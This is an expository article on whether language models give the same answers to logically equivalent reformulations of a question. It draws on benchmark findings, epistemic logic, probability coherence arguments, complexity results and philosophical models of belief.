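# Invariance of AI judgments under logically equivalent reformulations

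## What it means to give the same judgment to equivalent questions

A language model may change its answer when someone rewords a question. Suppose a prompt begins "Savir must be at the party." One version then asks whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there, and another asks whether it is not correct. Taken literally, both questions have the same right answer, which is No. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 2,400 such pairs to each of 29 models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Yes to 23.5% of the questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 84.5% of the same questions when they used "not correct" or "not valid".

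Part of that gap may come from an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues themselves point out. English speakers also use "Is it not correct that...?" rhetorically, to seek agreement, and on that reading Yes is the right answer. The model may have taken the two wordings as different questions, in which case it did not judge one question in two ways. The same doubt applies to many pairs of wordings, so "equivalent" needs an exact definition before contradictions can be counted.

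Consistency across equivalent questions matters in practice for oversight, in which people, or other systems acting on their behalf, check an AI system's outputs. If two questions really are equivalent but get different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and an overseer can know this without knowing which.

### Kinds of equivalence

The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it is true. Philosophers often describe them using possible worlds, which are ways things could be. "Snow is white" is true in the worlds where snow is white and false in the rest.

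Two sentences are necessarily equivalent when they are true at exactly the same possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the pair "2+2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". If mathematical truths hold at every world, no world separates these two, although they are plainly about different things. (An attitude that can tell such sentences apart is "hyperintensional", hence the entry's title.)

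Logical equivalence is stricter. It requires two sentences to be true in the same cases by logic alone, whatever their other words mean. "Not both A and B" and "not A or not B" are logically equivalent because each is false when A and B are both true, and true otherwise. The sentences about sums and triangles are not, because it takes mathematics to see that neither could be false. Another of the encyclopedia's pairs, a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of failing, isn't logically equivalent either, because getting from one to the other requires the arithmetic of chances and the fact that failing means not succeeding. People are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the 40% version. This is a framing effect, a difference in judgment produced by describing the same facts in different but equivalent words.

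Paraphrase is a looser relation. Two sentences are paraphrases if competent speakers would accept either as a way of saying the same thing. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) pair "Is it true that cats are mammals?" with a question asking whether, based on established facts, the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate, and few people would see a difference between the two.

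Logically equivalent sentences are not always paraphrases. In classical logic, "Mary is eating an ice cream" is equivalent to "Mary is eating an ice cream and John is either eating chips or not", yet nobody would offer the second as a paraphrase of the first. Paraphrases can also fail to be logically equivalent. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, rewords the question of whether an action is wise as whether it is appropriate, whether it makes sense, or whether the model would recommend it. These are fair paraphrases for most purposes, but an action can be appropriate without being wise, so a model that answers those two questions differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

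### Invariance and the two kinds of rewrite

Here, a judge is whatever gives the answers, whether a person or a program, and a rewrite is a rule that turns one question into another. A judge J is invariant under a class of rewrites if J(r(q)) = J(q) for every question q and every rewrite r in the class. A claim that a model is invariant should specify the class, because a model can be invariant under a change from active to passive voice but not under double negation.

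*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise defines invariance relative to a stated transformation, and requires that any correct solution to the original problem also be correct for the rewritten one, and vice versa. A rewrite that meets this condition is equivalence-preserving, even if it changes the problem's meaning. Replacing one mathematical truth with any other would qualify, so a judge would have to know all of mathematics to be invariant under every such replacement. An ideal reasoner who believes every logical consequence of its beliefs (philosophers call this logical omniscience) could pass very demanding tests of this kind. Nobody expects people to be logically omniscient, and the interesting classes of rewrites for testing a model are much narrower.

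The definition also applies to degrees of confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats confidence as a property of a whole class of equivalent questions, so all phrasings in a class must receive the same number.

Other rewrites are answer-reversing, meaning that they change the correct answer to its opposite. Gu and Chen illustrate both kinds with a small set of questions. The base version states that if it is raining the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is Yes. It remains Yes if the rule is rewritten as "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", but changes to No if the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" If the correct answer to a base question is "Cannot be determined", negating the question does not change the answer. Strictly speaking, giving opposite answers to opposite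 questions is a form of consistency, the wider property of answers that respect the logical relations between questions, and invariance is the case where that relation is equivalence.

Whether a rewrite preserves or reverses the answer is often a matter of judgment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asks models about moral dilemmas using pairs of questions that differ by one word, "Do you APPROVE...?" and "Do you OPPOSE...?". The two are intended as complements, so that a Yes to one implies a No to the other. Huang acknowledges that this is an assumption. A person with no view either way could honestly answer No to both.

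One remedy is to have people certify that the rewrites are equivalent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) studies models that apply a written safety policy, and has three annotators compare each policy with its rewritten version on six points, including force, scope and exceptions. Moving an exception clause elsewhere in the text preserves all six, so a changed verdict counts against the judge. But rewriting a policy that presumes content unsafe as one that presumes it safe changes the default rule, so a judge that applies the policy carefully may well change its verdict on a borderline case.

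A one-word answer to a negative question can be ambiguous. Linguists distinguish languages in which "yes" to "Is the ground not wet?" means that the ground is wet from languages in which it means that the ground is not wet. They usually place English in the first group and Japanese in the second, though speakers of a single language may do both. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) finds similar variety in models, and therefore infers the judgment from the full sentence a model writes. If the ground is wet, the expected answer of "No" follows the strict logical reading, and an English speaker who replies "Yes, it is" would be marked wrong despite having judged the ground correctly. A changed one-word answer is therefore weaker evidence of a changed judgment than it seems, though the ambiguity probably had little effect on Gu and Chen's results, because the models they tested mostly took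 the strict reading.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

The prompt consists of the user's text and any standing instructions. From it, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how the token is drawn. At temperature 1 the procedure follows the model's own probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Testers can't always choose the temperature. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects the setting, so the provider's default applies.

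Testers usually put two versions of a question in separate contexts (a context is all the text the model has when it answers), because a model's earlier answer becomes part of the text it responds to next. If both versions shared a conversation, the model could match its answers merely by copying the earlier one. Huang sent each of 1.35 million trials as a fresh request, and Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, also query a question and its negation separately. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) sets out to measure how much an earlier answer influences a later one. It inserts either a Yes or a No as the model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asks something else about chess and records how far the inserted answer shifts the odds of a Yes.

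A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. It often has an effort setting that influences how much it writes but doesn't guarantee that it writes any steps. In Huang's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. Hasan and colleagues switched written reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, so the party figures describe direct answers and may not apply to a model that reasons before answering.

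### Wording and chance

Because sampling is random, a model can give contradictory answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully prevent this. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated identical questions drawn from 500 hard legal cases at temperature 0, and the leading models of 2024 sometimes picked one party as the winner and sometimes the other. So when a model answers two equivalent wordings differently, the change in wording may not be the cause. A tester has to ask each wording many times to find out.

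*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered each of two questions 200 times. It answered No 198 times when asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and No 126 times when asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so No is correct for the first question and wrong for the second. Because the two places are at different latitudes, a judge with a settled view would have given opposite answers to the two questions. Random sampling alone is unlikely to explain No rates of 99% and 63%.

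We can use these counts to work out how much wording and chance each contribute to the variance in answers. We score each answer by whether it implies that the river is further south, so a No to the swapped question counts in favour, and we treat every answer other than No as a Yes. The verdict "the river is further south" then has a share of 1% under one wording and 63% under the other, or 32% on average. The variance of a single answer is 0.32 × 0.68, about 0.218. Each share lies 0.31 from the average, so wording accounts for 0.31², about 0.096, and random drawing accounts for the remaining 0.122. Chance therefore makes up more than half of the variance in single answers, even though the wording moves the verdict's share by 62 points.

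Several studies split their results in a similar way. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of the item, sensitivity to the prompt, and variation from run to run, while *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) distinguishes paraphrase uncertainty from sampling uncertainty. The proportions differ a good deal by task, so no standard correction for noise will work everywhere. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance to repeated sampling from one model, and warns that with a single sample per prompt, noise can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. When Huang had models rate moral acceptability on numerical scales, repetition accounted for only about 10% of the variation across equivalent forms in the median configuration, and the form of the question accounted for the other 90%.

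In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) address the problem with a baseline. They take reasoning puzzles with rules such as "If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, then she contributes to film preservation", replace the rules with logical equivalents, and compare the results with reruns of the original puzzles. Depending on the model, between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed after the rewriting, roughly 20 percentage points more than in the reruns. Most of the effect is therefore not sampling noise, but some of it could still be ordinary misreading. One rewritten rule opens "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and continues with "or she contributes". Its formula is exactly equivalent to the original, but the English wording doesn't make clear where the "not" stops applying.

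### Invariance and accuracy

A judge can be invariant and still be useless. For example, a judge that says "yes" to every question is right when asked whether cats are mammals, and right again when asked the double negation, whether it is not the case that cats are not mammals. If "mammals" is replaced with "reptiles", the judge is wrong both times but still invariant. Rewrites that preserve equivalence can't expose this judge, because its answer never changes. A rewrite that reverses the correct answer can, because the judge says "yes" both when asked whether it is true that cats are mammals and when asked whether it is false.

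Some real models come close. The smallest Qwen3 model that Hasan and colleagues tested correctly answered 99.7% of the affirmative questions whose answer was Yes, but only 3.0% of those whose answer was No. This pattern is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 54.8%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports models with the opposite tendency, which mostly answer No both when asked whether an action is wise and when asked whether it is unwise or a mistake.

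Accuracy on one wording does not guarantee invariance either. A judge that answers "yes" to the plain question about cats and "no" to the double negation would still be marked correct on a test that uses only plain questions. Only accuracy on every wording guarantees invariance, because correct answers to equivalent questions must agree. Accuracy on every wording can be much lower than accuracy on one. In Gu and Chen's benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got the base question and all four of its rewrites right in only 60.3% of families.

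## Why an ideal reasoner never changes its answer

### Knowledge and possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, usually describes a thinker by the possibilities they have not ruled out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka started this tradition in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this account an agent knows A when A is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this as a clause about a world w and a relation R, where wRw₁ means that nothing the agent knows at w rules out w₁:

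KA is true at w if and only if A is true at every w₁ such that wRw₁.

Suppose that A and B are equivalent, and that the agent knows A at w. Then the agent also knows B:

1. By the clause, A is true at every world that the agent has not ruled out.
2. A and B are equivalent, so B is true wherever A is true.
3. So B is true at every world that the agent has not ruled out.
4. By the clause again, the agent knows B.

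The argument works for any relation R, so it also applies to beliefs, true or false, if we use the worlds compatible with what the agent believes. It also covers necessarily equivalent statements, so an agent who knows that 2+2 = 4 knows every other necessary truth of mathematics.

Step 2 uses only half of the equivalence, that B is true wherever A is, so the same four steps show that an agent who knows A knows everything that follows from A. Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, give two examples of why this is unrealistic. Anyone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White has a strategy that never loses, and anyone who knew the product of two primes would know both primes.

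Giving the same judgment to equivalent questions requires less than logical omniscience. It requires closure under equivalence (whoever knows A knows its equivalents), whereas logical omniscience also includes closure under consequence (whoever knows A knows whatever A entails). *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) shows that, even in Hintikka's kind of model, knowing *whether* a sentence is true can be closed under equivalence without being closed under consequence. Someone who can see that it isn't raining knows that "it is raining and the match is off" is false, and so knows whether it is true. That sentence entails that the match is off, but the person may not know whether it is. By contrast, if A has the same truth value in all the remaining worlds, so does every equivalent of A, so anyone who knows whether A is true knows whether its equivalents are. Answering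 a yes/no question takes this kind of knowledge, so closure under equivalence is the property that matters here.

However, the weaker property nearly implies the stronger one. All logical truths are equivalent to one another, so a thinker who knows one of them and whose knowledge is closed under equivalence knows them all. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so a thinker who knows A also knows "A and B" and only has to infer B from it. Anyone who is invariant under every logical equivalence and can make that one trivial inference therefore knows all the consequences of each thing they know.

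One response is to read KA as "the agent is committed to A, given what it knows." Omniscience is less absurd on this reading, because people can be committed to things they have never thought about. If someone affirms A and denies its equivalent B, their commitments conflict whether or not they notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties. We would still lack a logic of knowledge itself, and a person with inconsistent beliefs would seem to be committed to everything, since everything follows from a contradiction. Another response is to change the model. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four ways to do this, including awareness and impossible worlds.

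### Probabilities and bets

A similar result holds for reasoners who are unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists three axioms for the probabilities of sentences. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

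Let A and B be logically equivalent. A and not-B are incompatible, because B is true whenever A is. But one of them must be true, because if A is false then so is B. So "A or not-B" is a logical truth, and by the second and third axioms

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) = 1.

B and not-B are incompatible too, and "B or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1. Therefore, P(A) = P(B).

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one at its own prices, but that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, at a price equal to its probability for a sentence, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. It prices A at $0.70 and the logically equivalent B at $0.60. A bookmaker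 sells the agent a ticket on A and buys a ticket on B from the agent, which leaves the agent $0.10 down. If A and B are true, the agent collects $1 on the first ticket and pays out $1 on the second. If they are false, neither ticket pays. Either way, the agent loses $0.10.

An agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but it would still have put different prices on tickets that pay out in exactly the same circumstances, which is the mistake the bets reveal. Escaping Dutch books doesn't make an agent well informed, because any prices that satisfy the axioms are safe from a sure loss, even very foolish ones.

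### Choices

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey remarks that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he calls absurd. Decision theorists now treat it as a separate principle that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Kenneth Arrow called this extensionality in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1982), and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Tversky and Kahneman noted that theorists usually assume the principle without stating it as an axiom. In expected utility theory, for example, an option is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, so the theory makes no distinction between two descriptions of the same option.

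Tversky and Kahneman also gave a more careful version. If a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, they should make the same choice under both, even if they haven't reflected. This is much weaker than invariance under all equivalences, because it excludes equivalences that ordinary reflection would not uncover. Experiments on framing show that it is still too strong to describe how people choose.

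An agent that violates even the weaker version can lose money without making any bets. Suppose it will pay a cent to swap X for Y when they are described one way, and a cent to swap back when they are described another way. After both trades, it has X again and two cents less.

### What invariance costs to compute

In propositional logic, which covers "and", "or", "not" and "if", a valuation assigns true or false to each basic sentence. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value under every valuation. We can check this by going through all the valuations, but each additional basic sentence doubles their number. Three basic sentences give 8 valuations, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

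There is no known fast method for deciding whether any two given formulas are equivalent, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input (polynomial time). Computer scientists classify the problem as coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check fast. Here, the proof is a valuation under which the two formulas differ. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every other problem in coNP. Recognising tautologies, the formulas that are true under every valuation, is a special case, because a formula is a tautology exactly when it is equivalent to "p or not p". A fast method for all cases would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most complexity theorists believe that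 P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

First-order logic adds "all" and "some", which makes equivalence even harder to check. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences are logically true, so none can decide which are equivalent. A program that searches for a proof that two sentences are equivalent will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

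These complexity results concern the hardest cases, so they don't excuse a model's mistakes on short sentences, such as answering two equivalent ones differently. For example, "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" contain only two basic sentences, so checking four valuations is enough to establish that they are equivalent.

Invariance also takes little computation if we require nothing else. A judge can pick one valuation in advance, such as the one that makes every basic sentence true, and answer each question by computing the formula's truth value under it in a single pass. Equivalent formulas have the same truth value under every valuation, so the judge is perfectly invariant without ever checking an equivalence. If we read its answers as probabilities of 0 and 1, they satisfy the probability axioms, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book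 against it. But the judge is completely certain about everything, including matters on which it has no evidence.

We can give the judge some uncertainty with little computation by having it fix a thousand random valuations and report the share in which a formula is true. It will still be invariant and coherent (its probabilities will obey the axioms). However, the claim that twenty unrelated basic sentences are all true holds in only one valuation out of 1,048,576. The chance that the sample includes such a valuation is about one in a thousand, so the judge will almost certainly give the claim a probability of 0, even though it is logically possible.

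Invariance is hard to combine with honest uncertainty. Suppose that P is coherent and gives a positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence that is true under at least one valuation. If A is a tautology, then P(A) = 1 by the second axiom. If A is not a tautology, some valuation makes it false, so not-A is satisfiable and P(not-A) is greater than 0. Then P(A) = 1 − P(not-A) is less than 1. A sentence is therefore a tautology exactly when P gives it probability 1, so computing P exactly is at least as hard as recognising tautologies. In first-order logic, the same argument shows that no algorithm can compute such a function.

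Taking evidence into account is hard for a similar reason. A judge that accepts the premises of a puzzle should consider only valuations that make them true. Finding even one such valuation means solving the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The judge with one fixed valuation avoids this difficulty by ignoring the premises.

### Standards for reasoners with limited time

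A reasoner with limited time to think may be unable to achieve full invariance, so we need a standard it can meet. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about logic. No amount of thought will reveal how an unseen coin landed, but a person can work out the 87,653rd digit of π without observing anything, and may be unsure of it only for lack of time. Standard probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1+1 = 2.

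The Dutch book argument has the same weakness. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. This standard seems unfair, since we don't call people irrational for losing bets on a race to someone who knows more about horses.

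**Hacking's rule.** *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (Ian Hacking, 1967) proposes a fairer test, which counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every possibility the agent has not ruled out. Suppose the agent that bought A at $0.70 and sold B at $0.60 does not know that they are equivalent. As far as it knows, A might be true and B false, which would gain it $0.90, or B might be true and A false, which would lose it $1.10. The $0.10 loss is certain for the bookmaker but not for the agent, so by this standard the agent has done nothing irrational. Once it learns that A and B are equivalent, only the loss remains possible, and it must set the same price for both.

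Hacking's rule requires an agent, at any given moment, to assign equal probabilities to sentences it knows to be equivalent. The rule therefore faults anyone who accepts that two sentences are equivalent but still judges them differently. But an agent can satisfy it trivially by failing to think, and so never recognising an equivalence. Hacking's idea of knowledge is also strict, in that someone can know p, and know that if p then q, but not know q because they have never put the two together. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that there is no sharp line between what a person knows right away and what they could know after significant thought, yet applying Hacking's rule requires us to draw one.

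Artemov and Kuznets measure the amount of work that reasoning takes. In *Logical Omniscience As Infeasibility* (2014), they observe that even a very complex inference almost always consists of simple steps. If we say that a rational agent can take each simple step, we seem forced to say that it can reach every conclusion. We can't avoid this by forbidding some kinds of step, since each of them is easy, so we have to limit the amount of work.

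Their stronger test, from the earlier paper, applies to statements of the form "F is known". A system of epistemic logic escapes omniscience if, given any valid statement of this form, a computer can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the statement's length. The usual descendants of Hintikka's logic fail this test unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In these logics, "F is known" is only one symbol longer than F, so if a proof of F were always easy to find from it, tautologies would be easy to recognise.

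Justification logics can pass this test. Their statements have the form t:F, "t is a justification for F", where t records how the agent came to know F. The statement also has to spell out the axioms that t relies on. Long arguments need long terms, which give a computer more to work with, and the test allows it more time. Suppose an agent has a reason t for A and a reason s for "if A then B". It can combine them into s·t, a reason for B. But t alone need not be a reason for B, even if A and B are equivalent.

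On this approach, the difficulty of moving from one equivalent statement to another depends on the length of the argument that connects them. An agent that claims to know B at a given time must be able to supply a reason from which a proof is easy to find, but it doesn't have to know every equivalent of what it knows. This seems incomplete for testing a reasoner, because the approach's test applies to the logic that describes an agent and sets no deadline for the agent to build the reason.

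Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction keeps the betting argument but restricts the bookmaker. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process of deduction publishes new theorems over time, and an outcome counts as possible until the published theorems rule it out. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

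"Logical Induction" gives the example of a trader that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If one is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of it and sells δ shares of the other. With prices of $0.60 and $0.70, it would buy a tenth of a share of the first, sell a tenth of a share of the second, and make one cent. It takes no risk because the two holdings cancel out. If the gap stayed that wide, the trader would make a cent every day forever, so a logical inductor can't leave it open.

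Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such reasoners exist by constructing an algorithm for one. In the limit, its probabilities are fully coherent, so equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. They also prove a result about the time before the limit. Suppose a fast program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, such as ever longer conditionals and their contrapositives. Then the difference between the probabilities that the reasoner assigns to the nth pair on day n shrinks towards zero as n grows. This happens even if proving the nth equivalence would take far longer than n days, so the reasoner in effect learns to follow a rewriting rule before it can verify the individual cases.

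The guarantees for any particular day are much weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion ignores any finite number of bad days. We also can't calculate how long to wait, because no computable function can take a provable sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the price is sure to stay within that margin of $1. The argument about honest uncertainty leads us to expect this. In the limit, the inductor gives probability 1 only to the provable sentences, and an algorithm can approach that function but can't compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical.

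Suppose an overseer finds that a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.70 to a sentence and 0.60 to its double negation. That alone would not show that the reasoner falls short of logical induction, no matter how long it has been running. But if the reasoner knows that the two sentences are equivalent, it immediately violates Hacking's rule.

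## How epistemic logic models thinkers who treat equivalents differently

Someone can know that Smith and Jones aren't both on time, yet be unsure whether Smith is late or Jones is late. If "late" just means "not on time", the two claims are logically equivalent, so Hintikka's account of knowledge can't describe this person. In 1975 the philosopher Max Cresswell coined the word "hyperintensional" for a place in a sentence where swapping logical equivalents can make a true sentence false. The blank in "She knows that ..." appears to be one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers now also use the term where swapping necessary equivalents can have this effect, and some argue that explanation and obligation are hyperintensional too.

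Logicians model hyperintensional knowledge and belief by adding impossible worlds, lists of sentences, topics or fragments to Hintikka's framework. These additions differ in which rewrites can change a belief.

### Impossible worlds and awareness

Under Hintikka's clause, a person knows a claim if it is true at every possible world they haven't ruled out. We can weaken this by adding impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. In 1965, Saul Kripke used worlds with abnormal rules to interpret some weak logics of necessity, and Cresswell applied impossible worlds to belief in 1970. Hintikka took up the idea in 1975, and Veikko Rantala usually gets credit for bringing it into epistemic logic in 1982.

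In the version that Halpern and Pucella describe, each impossible world has a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there exactly when it is on the list. The list can be inconsistent or leave things out. The clause for knowledge becomes:

The agent knows A if and only if A is true at every world, possible or impossible, that the agent has not ruled out.

Suppose a person has ruled out the possibility that Smith and Jones are both on time. Three possible worlds remain: only Smith is on time, only Jones is, or neither is. "Smith and Jones aren't both on time" and "Smith is late or Jones is late" are true at all three, so the person knows both. If we add an impossible world where the first sentence is true but the second isn't, only the first is true at every remaining world, so the person knows only the first.

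Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1988) took a different approach, which keeps the possible worlds as they are and gives the agent a list of sentences that it is aware of:

An agent knows A if and only if A is on the agent's awareness list and is true at every possible world the agent has not ruled out.

In the example, both sentences are true at all three possible worlds. If only "Smith and Jones aren't both on time" is on the list, the person knows that sentence but not the other.

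Awareness models and impossible-worlds models can both represent an agent that knows one of any two equivalent sentences without knowing the other. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that for any finite list of sentences, there is a model of each kind in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. The impossible-worlds model needs only one impossible world, where exactly the listed sentences are true. In the awareness model, the agent has ruled out every world, so it would know every sentence if awareness didn't limit its knowledge to the list. If we require the agent to leave at least one possible world open, the main new restriction is that the sentences it knows must be consistent with one another. It can still know a sentence without knowing its double negation.

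This freedom makes the two devices poor at explaining why knowing one thing sometimes guarantees knowing another. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) point out in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. We could get this result by allowing only lists that contain "Jones is late" whenever they contain "Jones is horrendously late", but then we would be assuming the result instead of explaining it.

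Both devices can be restricted in more principled ways. In one version of awareness logic, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic sentences in it. Someone aware of "Smith is on time" and "Jones is on time" is then aware of every combination of the two, and can't know that they aren't both on time without knowing that one of them is late. Mark Jago has proposed a kind of ranking of impossible worlds by how obviously impossible they are. A moderately competent agent can rule out a world where 2+2 = 5, but perhaps not one where Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Whether such an agent could accept a sentence and doubt its double negation depends on how obviously impossible we consider a world where the first is true and the second isn't.

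The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe what goes wrong in ordinary cases. In a 2026 blog post, Schwarz considers a chess player who doesn't notice that a move allows an easy checkmate. On the impossible-worlds account, the player gave some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. The opponent's bishop might be unable to move in that situation, or its move might be no threat, but neither description seems to match what the player was thinking. Schwarz concludes that the player has the relevant information but fails to access it.

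### Beliefs with topics

*The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) opens with the observation that physicians tend to believe that certain lung cancer patients should have surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate, but tend not to believe that such patients should have surgery with a 10% mortality rate in the first month.

Several familiar explanations of why people miss equivalences don't fit this case. A person may not know that their neighbour John is Jack the Ripper, because finding out takes investigation, but a physician who has the survival rate can get the mortality rate with easy arithmetic and no further investigation. The two sentences are also equally simple to read. Another explanation is that the person lacks a concept. King William III of England could believe that England could avoid war without believing that it could avoid nuclear war, because he had no idea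 what a nuclear weapon was, but physicians understand mortality.

Berto and Özgün's explanation is that the two sentences have different topics. "The mortality is 10%" makes people think about death, whereas someone can think about survival rates without doing so. To model this, they distinguish working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use, from long-term memory, which stores everything else a person knows and believes. A belief is active if it is available in working memory and passive if it is in long-term memory. (Every active belief also counts as passive, because working memory contains nothing that isn't in long-term memory.)

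A mathematician working on Fermat's Last Theorem may actively believe it while believing only passively that 7+5 = 12 and having no belief about a topology theorem whose concepts they never learned. All three are necessary truths, so under Hintikka's clause the mathematician would believe all of them in the same way.

There are several theories of what a topic is. On one of them, from the philosopher David Lewis, a topic corresponds to a question and sorts possible worlds by their answers. The number of stars, for example, puts all the worlds with no stars in one group and all the worlds with one star in another. Berto and Özgün don't choose between the theories and rely on only three constraints:

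1. Equivalent sentences can have different topics. "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" and "Either John passes the exam or not" are true at the same worlds, but only one is about triangles.
2. Topics have parts and can overlap. Mathematics includes arithmetic, and it shares some of logic with philosophy.
3. "Not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own. "John isn't handsome" is about John's looks, just as "John is handsome" is. "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about his height and looks.

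An agent's memory consists of a finite number of cells. Each cell has some information, which leaves certain worlds open, and a topic. One cell at a time is in working memory, and the clause for active belief is:

The agent actively believes A if and only if A is true at every world the active cell leaves open and the topic of A is part of the topic of that cell.

The clause for passive belief is similar, but it uses the worlds that every cell leaves open and a topic that combines the topics of all the cells.

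To apply this to a physician, let S be "These patients should have surgery with a 90% survival rate" and let M be the equivalent sentence about 10% mortality. We need two worlds, one where S and M are both true and one where both are false. Suppose the physician's first cell is about surgery and survival and leaves open only the world where S and M are true. The second cell is about surgery and mortality and leaves both worlds open.

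When the first cell is active, the physician actively believes S. M is also true at the only open world, but mortality is not part of the cell's topic, so the physician doesn't actively believe M. The physician does passively believe M, because only one world is open in both cells, M is true there, and the combined topic includes mortality. The physician also passively believes that S and M are equivalent, but isn't using that belief.

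The model needs a second cell because a difference in topic can't fully explain the physicians' answers. Anyone who reads a question about 10% mortality is thinking about mortality, so they meet the topic condition for M. If they still don't accept M, the active cell must leave open a world where M is false. In the model, the physician doesn't believe M because the information that favours surgery is in the cell about survival.

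The logic is demanding within a single cell. An agent who actively believes that John is tall and handsome also believes that he is tall, and can't actively believe at the same time that he isn't. More generally, if B follows from A, and the agent believes A and has the topic of B in mind, then the agent believes B.

Long-term memory can contain contradictions, which is realistic, but the clause for passive belief then has the awkward result that the agent passively believes everything that can be said about any topic it has grasped. Suppose one cell rules out every world where John is tall, and another rules out every world where he isn't. No world is left open by both cells, so every sentence is trivially true at all worlds left open by both. If the agent has grasped the topic of whether Rome is in Italy, it therefore passively believes that Rome is and isn't in Italy.

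### Beliefs in fragments

The memory cells belong to a tradition that goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis wanted to explain how people can have contradictory beliefs without believing everything. He proposed that a person's beliefs may be divided into fragments, each of them consistent. Someone can believe A in one fragment and not-A in another without ever combining the two.

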